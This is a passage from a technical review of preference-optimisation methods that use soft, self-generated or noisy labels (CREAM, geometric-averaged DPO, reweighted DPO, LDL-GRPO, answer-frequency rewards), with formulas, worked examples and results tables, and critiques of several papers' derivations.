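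This training used ordinary DPO with hard labels, so the probabilities were used only to rank the responses, but the same probabilities could also have supplied soft labels. If we treat the log-odds of each score as a reward, the Fibonacci pair gets a soft label of p = σ(0.71 + 0.62) = 0.79.

A soft label is useful if it is calibrated, so that a label of 0.8 is right 80% of the time. Repeated verdicts and token probabilities measure how strongly a judge favours an answer, which can differ from how likely that answer is to be right. The judge in the earlier example accepts a persuasive mistake with probability 0.95 and a correct answer with probability 0.8. When it accepts only one of the two, it accepts the mistake 83% of the time. A soft label of 0.83 for the mistake initially pushes the policy towards it about two thirds as strongly as a hard label would, and the policy still ends up clearly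 favouring the mistake.

### Agreement between training rounds

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, estimated the judge's reliability by comparing successive versions of the policy. They worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, for which prompted grading was so inaccurate that training on it lowered performance in the first round. They therefore ranked responses by the reward that DPO implies, log π(y) − log π₀(y), where π₀ is the initial model. Each round has five steps:

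1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The researchers rank the responses by the current policy's implied reward.
3. They rank the same responses by the implied reward of the previous round's policy.
4. They measure how well the two rankings agree and average the result over all prompts, which gives a single consistency rate C.
5. The policy trains on its top-ranked and bottom-ranked response to each prompt, with C as the soft label.

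The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. Five responses form ten pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 10.

If one policy ranks the responses A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them B, A, C, E, D, two pairs are reversed and τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The consistency of that prompt is (τ + 1)/2 = 0.8, which is simply the share of pairs in the same order. The loss is

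C · loss(top chosen, bottom rejected) + (1 − C) · loss(bottom chosen, top rejected),

and the push toward the top-ranked response is C − σ(h), as in the derivation above.

The idea is that two versions of a policy should often rank responses of similar quality differently, because small parameter changes can reverse the order. When the rankings conflict a lot, C is low and the policy learns only a weak preference.

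Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 and Llama-3. They fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples, then ran two rounds of self-scoring. The table gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks with answer keys, covering school science, everyday social situations and grade-school math (GSM8K). The outside reward came from a separate reward model, which the researchers supplemented with labels from the benchmark tasks.

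| Training | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-scoring | 49.35 | 49.35 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| Hard self-labels | 48.00 | 40.08 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Soft labels, hand-set constant | 48.22 | 49.95 | 80.89 | 81.29 |
| CREAM | 48.83 | 50.51 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Outside reward | 58.86 | 59.35 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

On Llama-2, training on hard self-labels lowered accuracy by more than nine points. CREAM prevented this loss but raised accuracy only about one point above its starting level, while the outside reward raised it by ten. Softening the labels made the bad ones less harmful but didn't supply the information the model lacked. Llama-3 ranked its own responses well enough for its accuracy to rise three points with CREAM and end higher than with the outside reward.

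CREAM kept its advantage when Wang and colleagues continued training Llama-3. After five rounds, average accuracy was 68.59 with hard labels and 82.73 with CREAM. CREAM's accuracy peaked at 83.65 in the third round and then declined slowly.

### What the consistency rate can't detect

The hand-set constant is an important control because it softens every label without measuring agreement. It recovered 9.9 of the 10.4 points that separate hard labels from CREAM on Llama-2, but only 0.6 of 2.7 on Llama-3. Wang and colleagues chose the constant by trying several values, and using the measured rate avoids that search.

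However, CREAM averages consistency across prompts and gives every pair in a round the same label, so it doesn't use agreement to tell reliable pairs from unreliable ones. In the first round, all pairs got the same label even though consistency was below 0.2 for 14% of the prompts and above 0.8 for 5%. In the example with 1,000 pairs, this corresponds to giving all of them 0.75. CREAM differs from the constant in that its rate changes from round to round.

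Wang and colleagues also compared CREAM with hard-label DPO whose loss they multiplied by 0.25 or 0.5. The scaled-down versions scored at most 81.32 on Llama-3, and they conclude that CREAM does more than shrink the update. This fits the formula, since only a soft label makes training stop at a finite margin. But the experiment is a weak test because they used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor in the loss largely cancels.

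The paper gives two values for the first round's consistency rate, 0.73 and 0.39. The lower value would be a problem because a label below one half trains the policy toward the response it ranked last. A low value wouldn't be surprising in this round, because the previous model is π₀, whose implied reward is always zero, so the researchers rank by log π₀(y) instead. The current policy's reward subtracts log π₀(y), which tends to make the two rankings disagree.

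Wang and colleagues call a rate of 0.39 acceptable, but their derivation of the loss only allows values between ½ and 1. It adds a penalty of strength λ on confident preferences, which gives a soft label of C = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ). If the rate really was 0.39, Llama-3 improved in the first round both when it trained toward its own ranking and when it trained against it, so the gain in that round would be little evidence that the rankings were good.

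By contrast, the second-round labels were too confident. Consistency rose to 0.92, but the rankings were right on at most about 70% of pairs, so the two versions of the policy must often have made the same mistake. This is to be expected, because each version learns from the previous version's labels. A label of 0.92 lets the margin grow to 2.4, whereas an accuracy of 70% would justify a margin of only 0.85.

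Measuring agreement with a more independent source helps the weaker model. Llama-2's average accuracy after one round was about 50.2 when agreement was measured with the outside reward, compared with 48.8 when it was measured with the previous policy. Llama-3's accuracy hardly changed. Self-Consistent Internal Rewards shares CREAM's weakness, but it at least judges agreement pair by pair.

### Scaling the update instead of stopping it

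*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) objects to how the mixed loss handles near-ties. When p is 0.5 and the policy has come to favour A, the loss pushes it back toward equal treatment, although either response would do. The paper's alternative replaces the probability of the chosen response with the weighted geometric average π(A)^p · π(B)^(1 − p), and that of the rejected one with π(A)^(1 − p) · π(B)^p. It does the same for the reference model. In the DPO loss, the exponents combine into a single factor:

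loss = −log σ((2p − 1) · h).

The push toward A becomes (2p − 1) · (1 − σ((2p − 1) · h)). At h = 0 this equals p − ½, the same as for the mixed loss. The two methods differ once the margin h moves away from 0.

| Label p | Mixed, h = 1 | Geometric, h = 1 | Mixed, h = 3 | Geometric, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.23 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.13 | 0.09 | −0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.21 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
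| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The geometric loss ignores exact ties (p = 0.5). But for any p above 0.5, its gradient never reaches zero, so a wrong label of 0.6 keeps moving the policy slowly in the wrong direction. The method lacks the finite margin that protects a policy when it sees the same wrong label many times.

The experiments trained a small model, PaLM 2-XS, on soft labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. The labels came from the probabilities of the verdict tokens, averaged over both orders of the responses. PaLM 2-L also compared each trained policy's responses with its own, and the table shows how often it chose the policy's response.

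| Dataset | Hard labels | Mixed loss | Geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, few confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

The geometric loss beat hard labels by 2 to 3 points on each of these datasets. The mixed loss, the kind CREAM uses, did worse than hard labels on four of the five, and the difference was largest where few labels were confident. According to the paper, the mixed loss teaches the policy to match the judge's probabilities, which is different from producing the best response. On the planning data, the mixed loss gave the best average accuracy at predicting which of two responses the judge preferred, but the policy trained with it wrote worse plans.

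These results are consistent with CREAM's. Limiting the labels' influence made the results worse when PaLM 2-L was the judge, because it was much stronger than the policy it labelled, but helped with Llama-2, whose labels were bad. Since PaLM 2-L was also the evaluator, the experiment shows which loss best transfers PaLM 2-L's preferences, whether or not those preferences are right.

### Discarding or reweighting doubtful pairs

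Developers can also leave out doubtful pairs. In the example with 1,000 pairs, dropping the 500 that the judge labelled 0.55 would cut the share of the push in the wrong direction to 5%, compared with 9% for soft labels. This would lose little useful information, because the judge was wrong on 225 of those 500. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a small study on making text sound more like speech, kept only the 307 of 382 pairs on which its judge gave the same verdict twice.

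Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, combined selection with softening. A reward model scores the policy's responses, and a separate estimator predicts whether the resulting label is right. The estimator processes each pair ten times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass. The researchers then compute

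uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the ten predictions,

and sample pairs with low uncertainty more often. The formula measures disagreement between the passes. If half of them give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, uncertainty is high. If all ten give 0.5, it is zero, so a pair can count as reliable although the estimator has no idea which response is better.

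The method also gives some weight to the reversed label, as the mixed loss does. The published formula would give the reversed label at least half the weight, so it probably contains an error. The researchers removed each part of the method in turn, using Zephyr-7B for AlpacaEval 2.0 and Qwen2-7B for the two mathematics benchmarks. The baseline is training on the initial labelled pairs alone.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | GSM8K | MATH |
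|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.12% | 88.5% | 55.8% |
| Full method | 13.04% | 88.9% | 56.3% |
| Without softening | 12.70% | 88.0% | 55.8% |
| Without the estimator | 10.84% | 87.1% | 54.7% |

On every benchmark, removing the estimator lowered scores more than removing the softening did. Without the estimator, both mathematics scores fell below the baseline. In a separate check of label errors, the estimator did only about 3% better than the simpler rule of keeping the pair with the largest reward gap. Both the reward model and the estimator were trained on existing preference data, so this method selects pairs using information that a pure self-judge doesn't have.

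Reweighting is a gentler form of selection that keeps each pair's hard label but varies how much the pair counts in training. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to set the weights from the difference and the sum of the two responses' implied rewards. To train this network without clean labels, they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then adjust the weights so that the policy's preferences stay the same after translation.

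They flipped 20, 30 or 40% of human preference labels at random and trained Llama-2-7B for one pass through the data. GPT-5.1 then compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the same flipped labels. The score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a policy that wins as often as it loses against ordinary DPO scores 1.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | Summaries, 40% flipped | Dialogue, 20% flipped | Dialogue, 40% flipped |
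|---|---|---|---|---|
| One soft label for all pairs | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Loss corrected for the flip rate | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Fixed weight σ(h) | 1.44 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Learned weight | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.24 |

The uniform soft label did worse than no remedy, probably because it allows for the same errors twice. If a fifth of the hard labels are wrong, their average push is already 0.8 − σ(h). Softening each label to 0.8 reduces the average to 0.8² + 0.2² − σ(h) = 0.68 − σ(h). At the start of training, when σ(h) = 0.5, the push therefore falls from 0.30 to 0.18. With 40% of labels flipped and each softened to 0.6, it falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss restores the push because it subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it.

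The fixed weight σ(h) reduces the influence of pairs whose labels contradict the policy, which counteracts DPO's usual emphasis on such pairs. For a pair with h = −3, the factor that scales the update falls from 0.95 to about 0.05. This fixed weight performs nearly as well as the learned weights in several of the tests. The learned weights separate correct from flipped labels less well as flips become more common. With 20% of labels flipped, correct summary pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41 for summaries, and 0.52 and 0.50 for dialogue.

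*TUR-DPO* (2026) weights pairs by uncertainty. With 20% of labels flipped at random, it kept 89% of its original win rate on GSM8K, while ordinary DPO kept 81% of its own. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie, and scales the update by its confidence.

### Soft labels from the policy itself

Random flips are an easy case for these methods, because a policy that has learned the general pattern from the correct labels can detect many of the wrong ones as exceptions. The amount of noise in these tests is realistic for self-evaluation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20%, but Llama-3's own rankings in the CREAM experiments were wrong on 30% of pairs or more. However, the tests leave out systematic error. If the judge favours long responses and the policy learns to do so too, the weight σ(h) rises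 for the wrong labels that this bias produces. Translating the prompt doesn't expose the bias, because it doesn't change which response is longer.

The 2024 paper on geometric averaging tested labels from the policy itself. As the policy wrote new plans, its own implied preference, σ(h), served as the soft label. The geometric loss did best, and hard labels made the policy worse. The formulas show that such a soft label contains little information. With p = σ(h), the mixed loss gives a push of p − σ(h) = 0, so the policy learns nothing from its current preference. The geometric loss gives a positive push whenever h is positive (about 0.18 at h = 1), and a hard label gives a larger one (0.27 at h = 1). Both strengthen the policy's existing preference, much as confidence rewards do, though the geometric loss does so more slowly.

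A soft label from the policy therefore has to draw on something besides the policy's current preference. *ConsistRM* (2026) averages a judge's labels over all earlier training rounds, which reduces the influence of any single round, but it uses the averaged labels to train the judge rather than a policy that writes responses. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) has the policy judge a whole group of its own responses, using one answer from a stronger teacher model as a fixed point of comparison, and turns the result into soft labels.

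## Does it help to spread the label over a whole group of responses?

A soft label for a pair divides the preference between two responses. A group label distribution divides it among all the candidate responses to a prompt. The usual formula turns the self-scores s₁, …, s_K of K candidates into weights that sum to one:

weightₖ = e^(sₖ/T) / [e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(s_K/T)],

where the temperature T controls how evenly the weight is spread. Suppose four candidates have self-scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and a random error then swaps the top two scores.

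| Target | Weights | Weight that the swap moves |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 100% |
| T = 0.05 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00, 0.00 | 76% |
| T = 0.25 | 0.55, 0.37, 0.05, 0.03 | 18% |
| T = 1 | 0.34, 0.31, 0.19, 0.17 | 3% |

The softer target also favours the better response less when the scores are right, so a smaller change isn't an advantage in itself. The benefit comes from including the other candidates. At T = 0.25, the top two together get 92% of the weight whichever comes first, so an error in ranking them has little effect on what the model learns from the clear difference between 0.8 and 0.3.

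GRPO already has this benefit when the self-scores are graded. Its advantages for these four responses are +1.15, +0.82, −0.82 and −1.15, so the gap between the top two is 14% of the gap between top and bottom. With the weights at T = 0.25, the gap between the top two is 35% of the full gap. Spreading the label should therefore help most when it replaces a majority vote or a single best-and-worst pair.

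### Matching a distribution over the candidates

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* calls its version LDL-GRPO, after label distribution learning. A small student model first learns to imitate a larger teacher. Training then repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. The teacher writes one response, the anchor.
2. The student samples K candidates.
3. The student scores each candidate with the anchor in view, and scores the anchor in the same way. A candidate's margin r is its own score minus the anchor's.
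4. Each candidate gets a weight proportional to σ(γr) · e^(r/τ), where γ and τ are constants.
5. The update moves the student's relative probabilities for the candidates toward these weights.

The last step minimises

KL(weights ‖ shares) + β · KL(π ‖ ref), with shareₖ = π(yₖ) / [π(y₁) + … + π(y_K)].

With two candidates, the first term equals, up to a constant, the mixed soft-label loss for pairs with β = 1 and no reference model. Like that loss, it stops changing the policy once the policy reaches the target.

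The paper proves that the weights keep the student's own ranking, and that the average margin under the weights is within τ · log K of the best. The second result guarantees little here. The researchers set τ to 1.2, so with four candidates the bound is 1.66, but the scores in their examples appear to run only from 0 to 1.

In the test of the method, a large Qwen3 model compared each student's responses with GPT-4o responses of similar length. The table gives the share of comparisons the student won. Both GRPO and DPO used the student's own anchor-based judgements, and DPO turned them into hard pairs.

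| Task | Student | Before | GRPO | DPO, hard pairs | LDL-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing under constraints | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 45.2% | 41.7% | 55.3% |
| Writing under constraints | Llama 3 8B | 51.3% | 48.7% | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| Counting problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 53.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Counting problems | Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 39.7% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Geometry problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 60.8% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
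| Geometry problems | Llama 3 8B | 43.7% | 43.2% | 61.8% | 61.3% |

LDL-GRPO beat GRPO every time, but the results don't show that soft targets were the reason. Hard pairs did almost as well on Llama, although LDL-GRPO clearly beat both alternatives on Qwen. The three methods differ in their loss functions, so a test of soft targets alone would keep the LDL-GRPO loss and change only the weights to winner-takes-all. The win rates in the table all match a whole number of wins out of 199, which suggests about 200 prompts per task and a standard error of about 3.5 points for each win rate.

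### What the shares do to long responses

LDL-GRPO bases each response's share on the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every token. At an average token probability of 0.8, a response 100 tokens longer than another is billions of times less probable. One candidate, often the shortest, therefore starts with nearly the whole share.

This matters because the push on a response's log-probability is its target weight minus its current share. Suppose the best of the four candidates is also the shortest and has a share of almost 1. The table compares the resulting pushes with those we get by computing the shares from π(y)/ref(y), as DPO does. At the start of training, that ratio is 1 for every response, so all four shares are 0.25.

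| Self-score | Target weight | Push with LDL-GRPO's shares | Push with shares of π/ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (shortest) | 0.55 | −0.45 | +0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | +0.37 | +0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | +0.03 | −0.22 |

LDL-GRPO lowers the probability of the best response here and raises that of the worst. This happens because its target assigns equal probability to responses with equal scores, whatever their lengths. The KL penalty can't prevent this change at first, because its gradient is zero while the policy and reference are identical.

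The published win rates give some indirect evidence that responses grew longer. On the two writing tasks, controlling for length lowered the student's win rate by an average of 8 points before this stage of training, 12 points after LDL-GRPO, and 16 points after DPO. A preference for length in the self-scores may therefore explain part of the change. Using the ratio to the reference model, or the average log-probability per token, would remove the shares' dependence on length.

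### Multiplying answer frequency by a judge's score

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, combined two kinds of self-evaluation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on mathematics problems with diagrams. Each update has four steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem.
2. Each response gets a reward equal to the share of the eight that give the same answer.
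3. A frozen copy of the initial policy scores each response from 0 to 1 for its answer, its reasoning and its use of the diagram. This score s becomes a multiplier for the reward.
4. The rewards become advantages through a formula based on a group label distribution.

With the reported settings, the multiplier is

1 + 0.2 · σ(s − 0.95) − 0.2 · σ(0.40 − s).

The judge's multiplier ranges only from 0.94 for the worst score to 1.03 for the best, a difference of about 10%. Among eight responses, the closest unequal vote is four to three, a difference of 33%. The judge's score can therefore never raise the reward for a less common answer above that for a more common one. It can only affect the ranking of responses whose answers are equally common, including those that give the same answer.

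The next table shows accuracy on two benchmarks with answer keys. "Distributional step" refers to the formula in step 4.

| Reward | MathVision | DynaMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 20.3 | 22.65 |
| Majority vote | 27.5 | 21.4 | 24.45 |
| Answer frequency | 25.2 | 20.5 | 22.85 |
| Judge's score | 27.3 | 21.1 | 24.20 |
| Majority vote and judge | 28.4 | 22.7 | 25.55 |
| Answer frequency and judge | 30.1 | 23.7 | 26.90 |
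| The same with the distributional step | 30.9 | 24.2 | 27.55 |

Answer frequency alone, the softer form of a majority vote, did worse than the vote. Adding the judge raised the average by four points, which is surprising for a multiplier with such a narrow range. This may be because the judge still ranks the responses when all eight agree, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns small differences into large advantages.

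The distributional step added only 0.65 points. On MathVision, its gain of 0.8 points amounts to two or three of the 304 test problems. The step also helped when the reward was frequency alone or the judge's score alone, but again only slightly, by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

Training on one set of geometry problems with the full method raised average accuracy across five benchmarks from 34.6% to 37.9%. Training with a majority vote instead raised it to 35.4%, and training with an answer key raised it to 37.7%.

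### Does the update match its stated target?

Wu and colleagues compute the advantage from the rewards R as

advantageₖ = Rₖ − log[e^(R₁) + … + e^(R₈)].

This is the logarithm of the response's weight in a group label distribution with T = 1. They conclude that training moves the policy toward that distribution, so the policy continues to assign probability to several good responses.

The formula doesn't support this conclusion. To match the target, the update would have to multiply each response's gradient by its weight, or subtract the policy's own log-probability from the advantage, and the published update does neither. The logarithm of the sum is the same for all eight responses, so it acts as a baseline, and subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update essentially unchanged. The update therefore maximises expected reward, as GRPO does. Without a KL penalty, its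 optimum puts all the probability on the highest-reward response.

For example, suppose the target gives two responses weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy already matches it. The advantages are log 0.6 = −0.51 and log 0.4 = −0.92. The average push toward the first response is 0.6 · 0.4 · (0.92 − 0.51) ≈ 0.10, so the policy moves away from the target and puts even more weight on the first response.

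With this baseline, the update lowers the probability of every sampled response, including the best, because a log-probability is never positive. If five responses give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, the advantages without the judge are −1.94, −2.32 and −2.44. The part they have in common is about ten times as large as the typical difference between them. Over many samples the common part cancels, but within one batch it shifts probability toward responses that the policy didn't sample. This adds noise and may also slow the loss of variety.

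Wu and colleagues found that the variety of responses still fell, as measured by pass@10, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. Average pass@10 over the two benchmarks was 57% before training. After training, it was 54% with their method, 53% with an answer key and 48% with a majority vote. They attribute the fall partly to wrong answers that both the vote and the judge favour. Since pass@10 also fell with the answer key, some of the fall must come from reinforcement learning in general.

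They also found that, on a batch of training problems, the vote and the judge chose the same answer 41.2% of the time before training and 73.8% after. The vote was right on only 48.6% of the problems after training, so the two must have chosen the same wrong answer on at least 25% of them. The judge can't correct the vote in these cases.

### Answer frequency without the answer tokens

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, also use answer frequency as a soft reward, but change which tokens it trains. Their method, outcome-masked GRPO, works as follows:

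1. The policy writes eight responses, each with its final answer in a marked box.
2. The policy reads its own solutions two at a time and gives a short final answer after each pair. With both orders, this adds 56 answers to the original eight.
3. Each original response gets a reward equal to the share of all 64 answers that match its own, plus 1 for a readable answer box.
4. GRPO updates the policy on every token except those of the final answer.

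The last step is meant to stop the policy from earning reward by making a common answer more probable regardless of the problem. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general tasks.

| Policy | Before | Majority vote | Outcome-masked GRPO | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.96 | 32.64 | 35.19 | 35.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.21 | 31.53 |
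| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.25 | 43.90 |

For methods that later collapsed, Ye and colleagues reported results from the checkpoint that scored best on labelled validation problems, so the difference from majority voting could be larger in practice.

The soft reward contributed little. Replacing it with a majority vote, with everything else unchanged, lowered the averages by 0.55, 0.17 and 0.44 points. Removing the mask lowered them by 0.99, 0.53 and 1.10 points, and training collapsed again even though the reward was still soft. Giving answer tokens a quarter of their usual weight in the update did no harm, but accuracy fell gradually at half the weight and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

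The mask prevents failures like the one in a majority-vote run where Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up answering 1 to nearly every problem and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

The paper offers a proof that masking prevents such a collapse, but the proof assumes that the policy would have to change a fixed fraction of its reasoning tokens, with a KL penalty that grows with length. A policy could instead learn to end its reasoning with a short sentence such as "so the answer is 1", which the mask doesn't cover. This didn't happen in about 590 training steps, or ten passes through 7,500 problems.

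### When answer frequency helps and when it hurts

If the policy gives each answer a with probability p(a), the average frequency reward is the sum of p(a)², which is also the probability that two independent samples agree. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy always gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. The optimum is therefore no better than with a majority vote, although the policy can change differently during training.

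Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, derive a formula for the path under an idealised update on a single question:

rate of change of accuracy = covariance(reward, correctness) / standard deviation of the reward.

When a question has one correct answer, accuracy rises if that answer's reward is above the average reward. For a frequency reward, the correct answer's probability must exceed the sum of p(a)² over all answers a.

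Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the correct one has 35%, and five others have 5% each. The correct answer's probability of 0.35 is above the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.295, so a frequency reward at first raises it, whereas a majority vote lowers it. But the probability of the leading wrong answer grows faster. If each round reaches its optimum with β = 1 and the new policy becomes the reference for the next round, the correct answer rises to 37% after two rounds, then falls to 30% after five, when the leading wrong answer has 66%.

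A correct answer that is initially much less common than a wrong one loses ground from the start of training. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe a hummingbird photograph that Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled "bird" in 21 of 32 samples and "hummingbird" in 4. The correct answer gets a frequency reward of 0.125, while the average is at least 0.45. After training, all 32 samples were "bird".

They tested two models on six sets of images, with no list of options to choose from. The table shows average accuracy.

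| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.9% | 46.2% | 43.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.7% | 31.9% | 28.6% |

The softer reward did more harm than the vote here. But on mathematics, *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) found a small benefit. Its reward was each answer's frequency divided by the average entropy of the responses that gave it, then normalised. Across two small models and two sets of competition problems, this scored 0.7 to 0.9 points above majority voting. The lead grew to between 2.3 and 4.0 points when the method also removed the rarest answers and added a bonus for uncommon answers with low entropy. The bonus can favour a correct minority answer, but only if the model is confident when it is right.

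### Spreading the weight can't correct the ranking

In the example with four candidates, suppose only the response that scored 0.3 is correct. It gets 5% of the weight at T = 0.25 and 19% at T = 1. Raising the temperature further brings it closer to an equal share of 25%, but never gives it more weight than either of the two wrong responses that scored higher. Any formula that gives higher scores more weight has this limit.

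Random mistakes in the ranking can still average out over repeated updates. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, a flatter target only slows the move in the wrong direction and limits how far it goes.

Changing the ranking requires different information. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained a judge on labelled examples from other datasets. They gave each distinct answer a reward proportional to its frequency times e^s, where s is the judge's log-odds that the answer is correct. "Hummingbird" gets a higher reward than "bird" only if its s is higher by more than log(21/4) = 1.66. With this reward, average accuracy on the six image sets rose to 60.8% for Qwen and 44.2% for InternVL.

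A control experiment shuffled the judge's scores among the answers to each question, which kept the same set of scores but broke their link with correctness. The table shows Qwen's accuracy with voting over 32 samples on questions about book covers (OCR-VQA), questions about photographs taken by blind people (VizWiz), and sketches of objects (ImageNet-Sketch). Frequency had a slightly higher weight for the two question-answering sets.

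| Reward | OCR-VQA | VizWiz | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 29.1% | 45.8% |
| Frequency and judge | 74.3% | 33.2% | 55.4% |
| Frequency and shuffled judge | 51.8% | 29.5% | 35.2% |
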